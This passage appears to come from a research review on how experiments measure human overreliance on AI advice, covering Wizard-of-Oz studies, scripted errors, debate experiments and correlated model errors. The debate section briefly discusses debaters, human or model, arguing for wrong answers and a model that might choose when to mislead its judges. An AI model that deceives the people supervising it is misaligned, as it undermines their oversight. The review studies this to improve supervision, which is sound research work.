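Wizards can also make mistakes on purpose. Jansen and Colombo (2022), in *Wizard of Errors*, built a web interface for this and tried it with ten design students, all of whom had used machine learning in at least one project. The students played the part of an image-recognition system that identifies ingredients on a kitchen counter. They watched a video of 12 ingredients going into bowls and, for each one, chose either the right label or one of four kinds of error. The system could confuse similar things (sugar and salt), give a wildly wrong label (carrot for sugar), pick out the wrong object, or recognise nothing. The students went through the video twice, once aiming for 50 percent accuracy and once for 70 percent.

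The students averaged 59 percent on the first run and 69 percent on the second. At first they were reluctant to be wrong as often as the task required, although a running score showed them how far off they were. The kind of error was a bigger problem than the number. The students mostly chose confusions that made sense to a human and hardly ever chose wild errors. Gaps in their own knowledge also shaped the errors they simulated. They mislabelled coconut oil, which some of them did not know well, 85 percent of the time, compared with an average of 32 percent for the other ingredients. They also gave higher confidence scores to correct answers than to wrong ones, though a real model can assign equally high confidence to wrong answers.

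Each of these habits would distort a study of overreliance. Sensible-looking confusions are easier to forgive than wild errors, and probably easier to miss. A confidence score that falls whenever the system is wrong gives participants a warning that a live model may not provide. The sample was small, however, and because the students responded to a recorded video, the experiment shows how wizards choose errors but not how users react to them. Researchers could take that choice away from the wizard by running a real model on similar inputs, recording its mistakes and confidence, and having the wizard follow that record.

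### Direct comparisons of wizards and automatic systems

A few studies have compared people's behaviour with a wizard and with a working version of the same system. *Differences in User Responses to a Wizard-of-Oz versus Automated System* (Thomason and Litman, 2013) used recordings of students talking to a spoken physics tutor. The wizard had an unusually small role, deciding only whether each answer was right or wrong, which the software did in the automated version. The rest of the tutor, including its questions, explanations and synthetic voice, was the same in both versions, and nobody told the students when a human was involved. Earlier studies had shown that people speak differently when they believe they are talking to a machine, but in this one the students' belief was the same in both versions.

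Twenty-one students used the wizard version of the tutor and 25 used the automatic one. The automatic tutor agreed with human judgments of correctness 87 percent of the time, and nearly three quarters of its mistakes were right answers it rejected. Thomason and Litman compared the two groups' answers to each of 111 questions on 10 features of sound and 69 of word choice. At least one feature differed significantly between the groups on 61 questions, which accounted for 67 percent of all answers.

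That figure probably overstates the difference. If all 79 features could be tested, the usual 5 percent threshold would give about four false positives per question. The researchers tried to correct for this by discarding differences that also appeared when they split the students at random, but a chance difference between wizard and machine often won't appear in a random split.

The consistency of the differences is more convincing. Pronoun use differed on ten questions and was higher with the wizard on all ten. Answer duration differed on 19 questions and was longer with the automatic tutor on 18, even though students tended to use fewer words with it. Some had begun to speak slowly and loudly, as people do when they expect to be misheard, and one took almost four seconds to say "yes". When asked how two forces compared, nine students told the wizard version "they are opposite" and three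 said just "opposite". With the automatic tutor, two used the full sentence and eight the single word. Thomason and Litman suggest that students had lost confidence in the system's accuracy. This is plausible, but they did not measure confidence, and the two groups came from separate experiments, so other differences between the students may have contributed.

Elmers, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors*, made a larger comparison using ERICA, the robot that the older adults talked to. In one task, the robot listened sympathetically while people talked about subjects such as food or travel, in 109 sessions with a hidden operator and 100 without. In the other, it conducted practice job interviews, 29 with an operator and 44 without. The researchers split participants' speech at pauses of at least a fifth of a second and analysed the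 stretches in between. They counted fillers, such as "um", and backchannels, short sounds such as "mhm" that show someone is listening.

| Participants' speech | Listening, autonomous | Listening, wizard | Interview, autonomous | Interview, wizard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a stretch (characters) | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.0 | 11.5 |
| Speaking rate (characters per second) | 6.0 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
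| Stretches with a filler | 27% | 30% | 46% | 30% |
| Stretches with a backchannel | 11% | 12% | 10% | 17% |
| Stretches with laughter | 2.4% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

People spoke faster, laughed more and gave more backchannels with the wizard in both tasks. With the wizard, they also spoke in longer stretches and used fillers in more of them when the robot was listening, but did the opposite when it was interviewing them. Anyone who used the listening results to predict these two measures in interviews would get even the direction wrong. Elmers and colleagues think the wizard made the interview feel more like a real one, which led people to avoid saying "um".

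All these differences were statistically significant, but some were tiny: in the listening task, the difference in length was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The tests also treated about 40,000 stretches of speech from only 209 sessions as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The recordings come from several different years, and the operators spoke in their own voices while the autonomous robot used a synthetic one. The comparison therefore shows how people responded to several differences at once, not just to human understanding.

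The study of older adults comes closer to measuring attitudes. Its operators could use only the kinds of response that the autonomous robot had, although they chose when to use them and spoke in their own voices. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the operated robot at 5.9 for understanding what they said and the autonomous one at 5.0. The operated robot also scored higher for empathy (5.8 against 5.1) and for how much participants wanted to talk to it again (5.4 against 4.6). Ratings of how well the robot encouraged them to talk were nearly equal, at 5.2 and 5.0. A study that used only the operated robot would have been roughly right about the robot as a patient listener but would have overestimated how well it seemed to understand. With only 20 participants, the small differences don't establish that the two versions were equivalent on any measure.

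These studies provide almost no direct evidence about trust or reliance. The tutor and the robot gave participants no advice to accept or reject, so nobody could over-rely on them. Shorter answers and slower speech may be signs of distrust, but people can speak slowly to a machine and still believe all its answers. To find out whether wizards change overreliance, researchers would have to give participants the same wrong advice in both versions and count how many follow it.

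Nor does a difference in behaviour mean that an experimental result will fail to transfer. Perhaps students talk more to a wizard but learn equally well from the same teaching method. The physics tutor offers some evidence on this, though it isn't conclusive. In a 2007 experiment with a wizard, students learned more when the tutor gave extra help after answers that were correct but uncertain. Litman and Forbes-Riley (2014), in *Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System*, report that the benefit in their earlier wizard work appeared only for women. They then tested fully automatic tutors on 67 students. One tutor responded to signs of disengagement, another to both disengagement and uncertainty, and a third to neither. They measured learning as

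learning gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

which is the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved. The averages were 51 percent for the tutor that responded to disengagement, 53 percent for the one that responded to both and 47 percent for the one that responded to neither, and these did not differ significantly. For men, responding to disengagement raised the gain from 39 to 62 percent. For women, no version was significantly better than another, and those whose tutor ignored their mood had the highest average.

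The benefit seemed to go to women in the wizard experiment and to men in the automatic one, but the automatic experiment tested a different combination of responses, and some of its groups had as few as seven people, too few to show whether one effect differs from another. A poor detector could also explain the weaker results, because extra help for uncertain students is of little use if the system can't tell who is uncertain. Drummond and Litman (2011), in *Examining the Impacts of Dialogue Content and System Automation on Affect Models*, found that a detector of uncertainty worked slightly better on users of the automatic tutor when it was trained on data from other such users than when it was trained on data from a similar number of people who had talked to a wizard. It scored 58.8 with the automatic tutor's data and 56.7 with the wizard's, on a measure that combines missed cases and false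 alarms. They did not test whether the difference was significant.

### People who openly stand in for future AI

In some experiments, people openly play the part of an AI system. The best-known examples concern debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two systems argue for different answers, and a human judge who couldn't work out the answer alone decides between them. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell proposed running the experiments with people in every role, because language models at the time argued too poorly to test the method. They wanted to learn whether judges could recognise the truth in a debate, and the judge would be a person in the real system too.

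In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who had read a long passage to argue for a correct or an incorrect answer to a question about it. Judges who had not read the whole passage did no better with these arguments than without them. A follow-up study added a round of counter-arguments, which did not help either.

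In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges saw none of the passage except short quotations that the human debaters chose to reveal. They picked the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent after talking to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage of debate largely disappeared. The researchers concluded that debate works better as debaters become more skilled, but that a single adviser becomes more dangerous with greater skill.

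Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested language models as debaters on similar reading questions. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with a debate and 60 percent with no help. Judges became more accurate when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters, which fits the earlier conclusion about skill. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after talking to a single AI adviser.

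The human experiments only partly predicted the model results. The failure in 2022 did not recur with models, though the change of format may explain that better than the change from people to machines. The success in 2023 correctly predicted the direction of the effect for later models but not for GPT-4, the model available at the time. Skilled human debaters were therefore a better guide to future systems than to current ones, as Irving and Askell had hoped. The sizes of the gains can't be compared, because the human study found a gain of 10 points for debate over a single adviser, while the 28-point gain in 2024 was over no help at all. In both experiments the researchers told the debaters which answer to defend, so neither shows how well judges would do against a model that decides for itself when to mislead them.

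### Language models as wizards

Language models can now take the wizard's role. In *On LLM Wizards*, Fang, Arechiga and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate a chatbot that tries to persuade people to buy an electric car, switch to green household equipment or give to charity. GPT-4 stood in for a specialised chatbot so that the researchers could learn how people might react to one before anyone built it. As a precaution, before any human took part, they had GPT-4 talk to copies of itself playing the participants and screened the resulting 131 conversations of 25 messages each.

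The messages were polite and cheerful whoever the simulated participant was, but they became more alike as the conversations went on, and some conversations went off topic. A model acting as wizard avoids the typing errors and much of the waiting that revealed the human wizards, and it can handle thousands of sessions at little cost. But researchers lose control of the wording and can't be sure that the model will follow its instructions. If they tell it to give 5 wrong answers in 20, they have to check the transcripts to find out whether it did. If the planned product will also run on a language model, there may be little left to simulate, and the study becomes a test of one live model with one set of instructions.

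Hybrid set-ups put a person between the model and the user. *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz* (Gmeiner, Holstein and Martelaro, 2025) describes one in which GPT-4o followed people's speech and screens as they designed an engine bracket, and suggested questions and tips. A designer acting as wizard could review the suggestions and decide what to send. In the live sessions, the model often misread what users were doing, so the researchers separated the step in which it interprets the user's actions from the step in which it writes a message, and let the wizard overrule the model.

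Having a wizard screen a model's messages is close to Kelley's practice in the 1980s of stepping in wherever the program failed, and it is similarly suited to improving a system. It is much less suited to measuring overreliance, because the wizard changes both the number and the kind of errors that users see. Suppose a model gets 20 messages in 100 wrong and the wizard blocks 15 of them. Users receive 85 messages, of which 5, or about 6 percent, are wrong. The wizard missed those five, so they are probably harder to spot than the model's average error. Users might follow a larger share of them than they would of the unfiltered model's errors, and still make fewer mistakes overall. If researchers keep the blocked messages, they can at least report the model's own error rate, and they can later show those messages to other participants to find out how many people would have believed them.

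## Experiments with scripted or selected advice

A hidden operator changes the errors that users see, often unintentionally. Researchers who want to control exactly which errors users see can use scripted or replayed output instead. Much of the evidence on overreliance comes from such experiments.

### One trial, step by step

In the most complete version of a trial, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer, which the researchers score as right or wrong. Suppose she is shown a photograph of a meal and has to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. She correctly picks the rice, but the AI fails to detect the rice and advises removing the carrots. If she switches, the advice has turned a right answer into a wrong one. If she had picked the carrots from the start, her final answer would also match the advice, but the advice would not have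 changed it.

Many experiments show participants the advice at once, without first asking for their own answer. This is quicker, and closer to how people use an assistant that answers as soon as they ask. But the researchers can't tell whether the advice changed a particular participant's answer or the participant would have given the same answer without it. They can only compare the group with a second group that answers the same questions without advice.

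Asking for a first answer also changes how people use the advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which people accepted less advice, whether it was right or wrong, when they had to answer first or wait for it. So trials that ask for a first answer, which measure overreliance best, probably also reduce it.

### A food adviser that did not exist

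In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think harder about an AI's advice, one of which was to have them answer before seeing it. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the choices of 199 of them. Each person saw 26 pictures of meals. For each meal, they chose which of about ten listed ingredients to remove, then picked a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour from a second list. Two of the questions were for practice, and the AI gave wrong advice on six of the other 24, so its accuracy was 75 percent.

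The researchers write that they simulated the AI instead of training a model because they wanted "control over the type and prevalence of error the AI would make". In all six errors, the simulated AI failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing the one with the second most, which on these plates contained few. Beside each suggestion, participants saw an explanation that gave the carbohydrates saved and the flavour similarity, which the researchers had calculated from a real database of flavour molecules.

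Two designs showed the advice and explanation immediately, and one added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three others were "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine for devices such as checklists that interrupt quick judgement. Depending on the design, participants had to click a button to see the advice, answer first and then revise, or wait 30 seconds with a message on screen that the AI was processing the image. A sixth design had no AI. Each person used a different design in each half of the session.

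| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Designs that forced people to think cut overreliance from 64 to 48 percent, but people using them still did much worse on these questions than people with no AI. For the whole decision, which combines removal and replacement, the reduction was smaller, from 30 to 26 percent, and not significant.

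Nor did forcing raise accuracy over the whole session, and the figures suggest why. If 8 percent of choices were right on the quarter of questions with wrong advice, and 56 percent were right overall, then about 72 percent must have been right when the advice was correct. The same calculation for the forcing designs gives about 67 percent. Forcing therefore gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. If the AI is wrong in a share p of cases, the net change in accuracy is

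19p − 5(1 − p)

points, which is positive only when p is above 5/24, or about 21 percent. At the 25 percent that the researchers chose, forcing helps very slightly. With an AI that is wrong in 5 percent of cases, it would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. This is a rough estimate, because the 5-point loss comes from subtracting rounded averages and people may react differently to rarer errors. Still, whether the intervention is worth using depends on a number that the researchers set by hand.

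### What "75 percent accurate" means

The same laboratory had already used 75 percent accuracy a year earlier. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave everyone wrong output on questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23 of 24. Later researchers have adopted the figure and cite *To Trust or to Think* for it. Mastrianni and colleagues, who tested advice for treating injured children, explain that they needed enough wrong recommendations to measure overreliance, but not so many that people would stop trusting the system, a reaction close to what psychologists call algorithm aversion. The figure is therefore a compromise that suits the experiment, not an estimate of how often any deployed system is right.

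Studies also count accuracy differently. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) gave 32 people augmented-reality headsets and 20 seconds to pick which of four coffee machines in a two-floor building would get them a coffee soonest. A simulated AI highlighted one machine. In each set of eight trials, it suggested the best machine five times, a middling one twice and the worst one once. The researchers gave half a point for a middling machine, so the AI's average score was (5 + 1 + 0)/8, or 75 percent. Under the food experiment's stricter count, only the best machine would be correct, and the AI's accuracy would be 62.5 percent.

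Participants saw the machines either on a flat map or through an "X-ray" view that made the walls transparent. They accepted an average of 1.41 of the three poor suggestions in each set with the X-ray view and 0.72 with the map, or roughly 47 and 24 percent. Part of this gap came from the view itself, because people chose worse with the X-ray view even without advice, with a median score of 0.66 against 0.88. They would have picked some of those poor machines anyway, so the 47 percent overstates the harm done by the advice. The advice still did some harm, since scores with the X-ray view fell 0.16 below the level without advice when the AI was wrong. Scores with the map showed no significant fall.

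### Where the errors fall

Mastrianni and colleagues built 12 short cases from the records of past patients and showed them to 35 clinicians from six health systems. A recorded voice described each patient for about a minute and a half, and the clinicians had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide on treatments, including a blood transfusion and brain surgery. In half of the cases, recommendations on these two treatments appeared once the voice had finished. Nine of these 12 recommendations were right. The researchers wanted the other three to be mistakes that a real system might make, so they chose decisions that a statistical model of past patients rated as close calls.

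The clinicians' answers show that a simple count of agreement can be misleading. In 71 instances, a clinician was still working on the case when a wrong recommendation appeared. The final answer matched the recommendation in 34 of them, so overreliance by the usual measure was 48 percent. But in 26 of those 34, the clinician had already chosen that answer before the recommendation appeared. Of the other eight answers, two were switches to the wrong advice and six were first answers given after it appeared. The advice can therefore have produced at most eight of the 71 answers, or 11 percent, although it may have discouraged clinicians from reconsidering some of the others.

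Putting the errors on borderline decisions makes this problem worse, because clinicians often get those wrong unaided. The odds of a correct answer were almost six times higher on decisions that were not borderline. The researchers also found no sign that correct recommendations led to more accurate answers than incorrect ones. Clinicians were more accurate with recommendations and a summary of the patient's data than with no AI, but since the quality of the recommendations made no detectable difference, the summary may explain some of the improvement.

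In the food experiment, by contrast, anyone who compared the AI's list of ingredients with the picture could see that something was missing. The simulated systems in the two experiments had the same accuracy, but the food experiment tested whether people check advice against the evidence in front of them, while the other tested whether experts stick to their own judgement in close cases.

Placement can even decide whether an intervention seems to work. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, had 200 people read short biographies and name each person's profession from a list of five, with advice from a real classifier. Half of them also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had influenced the prediction most. The researchers measured how hard each biography was by how much people disagreed about it without advice:

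d = 1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8

Here a is the share of people who gave the most common answer. If everyone agrees, d is 0. If people guess at random among the five professions, a is 0.2 and d is 1. If 60 percent agree on a biography, d is 0.5.

Explanations reduced overreliance when the biographies were easy. The benefit disappeared as the biographies got harder, and explanations may have increased overreliance on the hardest ones. This resembles the earlier invented example, where explanations exposed obvious errors but not plausible ones. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports a similar pattern when people were told in advance where an AI tends to fail. Across three experiments, the benefit depended on how obvious the failures were and whether people could correct an answer once they knew it was wrong.

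The biography experiment showed people real predictions from a classifier, but not a representative sample of them. The classifier was right 89 percent of the time on test data. The researchers showed each person 14 correct predictions and 5 wrong ones, which lowered the accuracy to 73.7 percent and more than doubled the error rate. They also discarded 11 of 30 wrong predictions because most volunteers in a preliminary test had made the same mistake as the classifier. This was sensible for measuring influence, since nobody can tell whether a person who shares the AI's mistake was following the AI. But it removed the errors that people are least likely to catch in practice.

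### Errors that users can learn to expect

People who use a system for long enough may learn when to doubt it. Whether they can depends on the pattern of its errors, which a percentage leaves out. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, varied that pattern directly. Workers on Mechanical Turk played a game in which objects of different shapes, colours and sizes passed along an assembly line, and an AI named Marvin judged whether each was defective. The worker could accept Marvin's judgement, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 if it was wrong, or press a button to have the answer computed, which earned nothing. If q is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average when

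4q − 16(1 − q) > 0

which means that q has to be above 80 percent. The researchers assigned defects by an arbitrary rule, so workers had no way to judge the objects themselves. They could earn money only by learning where Marvin went wrong.

In the simplest version, Marvin was wrong about every object that fitted one description, such as small circles, and right about all the others. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and worked out only about halfway through that colour didn't matter. Workers scored less when the errors fitted two descriptions instead of one, such as red squares as well as small circles. They also tended to score less when the objects had more features.

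The researchers then made the pattern less reliable. When Marvin was wrong about 70 or 85 percent of the objects that fitted the description, but never about the rest, workers still improved over time. When it was wrong about 85 percent of the objects that fitted and 15 percent of the others, they hardly improved, and only about half of them chose the better option even late in the game. Bansal and colleagues take this to mean that people struggle to learn a pattern with random errors on both sides. Another possible reason is that even a worker who had learned the pattern perfectly had little financial reason to act on it. If Marvin is wrong about 15 percent of the objects that don't fit the description, accepting its judgement on one of them earns an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it is never wrong about them.

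Two features of the game study probably made learning look easier than it would be elsewhere. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, which must also have removed some who tried and failed to learn. Workers also found out after every round whether they had been right. Participants in the coffee-machine and biography experiments never found out, and a doctor may not learn for months that advice was wrong.

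Bansal and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate systems can produce different results when people use them. Other researchers have done little to follow this up, and the 2026 conference paper *Navigating AI Errors* still describes comparisons between patterns of AI errors as scarce. Most experiments with scripted advice test a single pattern of errors, so they can't show whether their results depend on that pattern.

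### The wrong task and the wrong measure

A study with a simulated AI can also mislead because of the task researchers give people. In the 2020 food experiments, the simulated AI judged whether a meal contained more than a certain percentage of fat. It explained its decisions by either showing four similar meals or listing the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, which is a common way of testing explanations. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's help.

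When people had to predict the AI's answer, 62 percent preferred the version that showed similar meals, but when they had to make the decision themselves, 63 percent preferred the version that listed ingredients. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Both tasks used the same simulated AI, so replacing it with a live model would not have removed the discrepancy. They argue that people have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer but can ignore the explanation when making a decision.

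Trust ratings were no better a guide. People making the decision trusted the ingredient lists more than the similar meals (3.68 against 3.44 out of 5). But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly only 48 percent of the time with the lists, compared with 63 percent with the similar meals.

In a smaller follow-up reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, 11 people made the same decisions in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction task had. The researchers suspect that talking made participants pay more attention to the explanations. A sample of 11 gives only a hint of such an effect, but it would matter because thinking aloud is a standard way of testing software.

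### Long sessions

Experiments on AI advice often ask for 20 to 50 decisions in a row, and people may stop checking the advice. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* with 47 participants, who each classified 50 biographies. The predictions came from a real classifier, but the researchers arranged them in ten blocks of five, with one wrong prediction in each. This let them measure overreliance ten times during the series instead of once at the end. They shuffled the blocks for each person, so the later errors were no harder than the earlier ones.

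Among people who did everything in one session, the fitted trend in overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, from 47 percent in the first block to 60 percent in the last. Their time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. If the overreliance trend is right, a study with the same people and the same AI would report overreliance of about 48 percent if it stopped after ten biographies, and about 53 percent if it used all 50.

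Tiredness is only one possible cause of the rise in overreliance. People may also come to trust a system that is right four times in five, and that would happen in ordinary use too. To separate these explanations, the researchers had some participants do one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. If long sessions caused the overreliance, these participants should have shown less of it, but one analysis found more and another found no significant difference. With about 12 people in each of the four groups, neither result is reliable. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may have been more annoying than restful. The experiment shows that overreliance can grow during a study, but not whether the study itself caused the increase.

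### Whether participants have to believe in the AI

Most experiments with scripted advice tell participants something untrue. Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, compares this with experimental economics, where journals generally reject studies that deceive participants. Economists object that people who suspect deception behave differently, and that people who learn they were deceived bring their suspicion to the next experiment. Collins argues that findings from fake AI are useful and generalise only if participants believed the AI was real and it produced the same behaviour as a real one would. Researchers rarely test either condition.

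Some studies deceive participants about a real AI. According to Collins, *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) examined anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. The researchers told participants that a model was 85 percent accurate and picked practice questions on which this was true. The model's accuracy was 70.8 percent over the whole training set and 66.5 percent on test data. In the main part of the experiment, the researchers also reversed some of its predictions, which lowered the accuracy of the advice to 58.3 percent. They defend the gap as realistic because a model often does worse on new data than on the data its makers tested it on.

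Collins replies that the researchers had given participants good reason to trust the model, so trusting it was not a bias. Someone who would be right 70 percent of the time alone should follow an adviser that is right 85 percent of the time and usually ignore one that is right 58 percent of the time. A participant who believed the researchers and followed the advice was reasoning well from false information. The objection is sound for the amount of overreliance, but it has less force against comparisons within the experiment. Rastogi and colleagues also found that people moved away from wrong predictions more readily when they had more time, and the false 85 percent figure cannot explain that difference if everyone heard it.

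The harm to other experiments is harder to judge. Many studies recruit from the same websites, where some workers take part in research all day and presumably often learn afterwards that the AI was fake. Collins suggests that this makes them behave differently in later studies, including studies without deception. That is plausible, but Collins offers no measurements. Workers who have learned to expect planted errors would probably accept less wrong advice than ordinary users, but the effect on overreliance could be large or negligible.

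The main argument for scripted advice is that controlling the errors lets researchers measure their effects. A live model tends to fail on particular kinds of case, so if people do badly when it is wrong, the advice may have misled them, or the cases may have been hard for everyone. In the 2020 food experiments, wrong output was assigned to meals at random, so hard meals were no more likely to get it than easy ones. In the 2021 experiment, 49 percent of people with no AI answered correctly, compared with 8 percent of people who immediately saw wrong advice on the same questions. The 41-point difference is an estimate of the wrong advice's effect. Researchers have used the same kind of control with experts, by giving radiologists false AI ratings.

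Such control is also possible with a real model if researchers change a random selection of its answers, much as Rastogi and colleagues reversed predictions. Researchers can be more open with participants too, as Mastrianni and colleagues were when they told their clinicians that the system would sometimes be wrong, but not how often.

Participants' disbelief in a simulation can distort measured rates more than comparisons between designs. Suppose that a fifth of the participants in the 2021 food experiment saw through the simulation and ignored the advice. The rates among those who believed the simulation would then be 80 and 60 percent, rather than the measured 64 and 48 percent, but forcing would still reduce overreliance. The comparison would be misleading only if one design were more believable than another. That is possible here, since some participants watched a message about image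 processing for 30 seconds and others saw the advice at once.

We can therefore be confident that people follow wrong advice even when they could have managed without it. This doesn't depend on the AI being fake, because people also followed many of the wrong predictions that came from real classifiers. There is reasonably good evidence that forcing people to think reduces overreliance when a careful look would reveal the error, but it comes from a single food task. Whether it improves decisions overall depends on the error rate. The figures of 64, 48 and 47 per cent depend as much on the errors the researchers chose as on the people who followed them.

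## How the errors of live models differ from scripted ones

In the 2021 food experiment, the scripted errors were on questions that people without AI found slightly easier than average. Real models tend to make errors on questions that people find hard. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people with two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, on 3,957 questions about matters such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. The most common answer among three people working without AI was right on 62.5 percent of all questions, but on only 36.7 percent of those that Sonnet got wrong.

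Live models' errors tend to be correlated, meaning that they coincide more often than they would by chance. They also tend to be well written, and they can depend on what the user has just said. Scripted errors usually have none of these properties, and these omissions don't always bias a study in the same direction.

### Errors that the model and the user share

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to work out how often two models accept the same false claim. It applies equally well to a person and a model. If the person errs on a share p of cases and the model on a share q, the share that both get wrong is

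pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is zero if the errors are unrelated.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person working alone errs on 30 percent of cases and a model on 20 percent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent, of cases. That is 30 percent of the model's errors, so the unaided person is right on the other 70 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on

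0.06 + 0.5 × √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.152

or about 15 percent of cases. That is 76 percent of the model's errors, which leaves the person right on about 24 percent. Neither party has become less accurate, but the person can now catch far fewer of the model's mistakes. At a correlation of 0.76, the highest that these two error rates allow, the person would catch none.

The effect of this on a study's result depends on how the researchers count overreliance. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and people who start with the right one give it up half the time when the model disagrees.

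| Out of 100 model errors | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Person had already made the same mistake | 30 | 76 |
| Person was right and switched to the wrong advice | 35 | 12 |
| Person was right and kept the right answer | 35 | 12 |
| Final answers that match the wrong advice | 65 | 88 |

The middle column shows what happens when researchers place a script's errors at random. If they count every final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance, they will report 65 percent when the live model's figure would be 88 percent. But they will overestimate the harm, because the wrong advice leads people to abandon 35 right answers with the script and only 12 with the live model. The share of right answers that people give up is the same in both columns, so it is the safest of these figures to apply to a live model. Even that share may be too low in a scripted study,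 because people are probably less sure of their right answers on questions that are hard for everyone, and quicker to give them up.

Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors. This may be higher than in ordinary use, because they kept only question sets on which a test model scored below 70 percent. They also accepted answer keys that were as little as 90 percent accurate, and when the key is wrong, a person and a model that both answer correctly appear to share an error.

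Shi and colleagues also found that people shown three suggested answers from Sonnet were right on 20.6 percent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, down from 36.7 percent without help. On the questions that Sonnet got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5 to 61.7 percent, which obscures how many fewer of the model's errors people corrected. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so the help may not have caused the whole drop. On some questions, the assistant also lacked the web search that Sonnet had when it answered alone.

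The correlation varies greatly between tasks. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. The errors correlated at 0.96 on questions about future events and at 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. The higher figure may partly reflect how forecast errors are calculated. Two forecasters who know nothing and always answer near 50 percent will both be about 50 percentage points too low when an event happens and about 50 points too high when it doesn't. Their errors will correlate strongly although neither has influenced the other. A correlation between forecast errors therefore can't be used directly in the formula above, which is for answers that are either right or wrong.

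### Errors that cluster by type of case

A model can also fail more often on some kinds of cases than on others. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. About half of the wrong answers on those items were "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5 percent of all items. Someone who used these models for long enough could learn to distrust the answer "contradiction".

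Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether questions that need the same missing knowledge go right or wrong together when one model answers them repeatedly. Ali found no detectable pattern when the answers were drawn independently, which is some evidence against this kind of clustering. This doesn't contradict Kohli, because a model can be bad at a whole class of questions and still succeed or fail on each one separately from run to run. Ali did find a pattern when all the questions in one run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Replies in a conversation also share earlier text, so their errors may cluster more than errors on separate questions, though Ali did not test conversations.

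Researchers who prepare advice usually balance the types of case instead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were fairly priced. The researchers balanced the 64 listings by whether the price was fair or excessive, and by whether advice based on the photographs agreed with advice based on the car's listed details. Balancing makes the comparisons precise, but the four combinations are unlikely to be equally common in a real market.

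Whether errors cluster makes little difference to overreliance among first-time users, since they have had no chance to notice the pattern. Experienced users may have learned when to check, as workers did in the assembly-line game, but only where they can recognise the risky type of case. If so, a study that scatters its errors at random would overestimate how much wrong advice they accept.

### Errors that several models share

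A user who doubts one model can ask another, but the second model often makes the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models chose the same wrong answer in 42 percent of the cases where both were wrong, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

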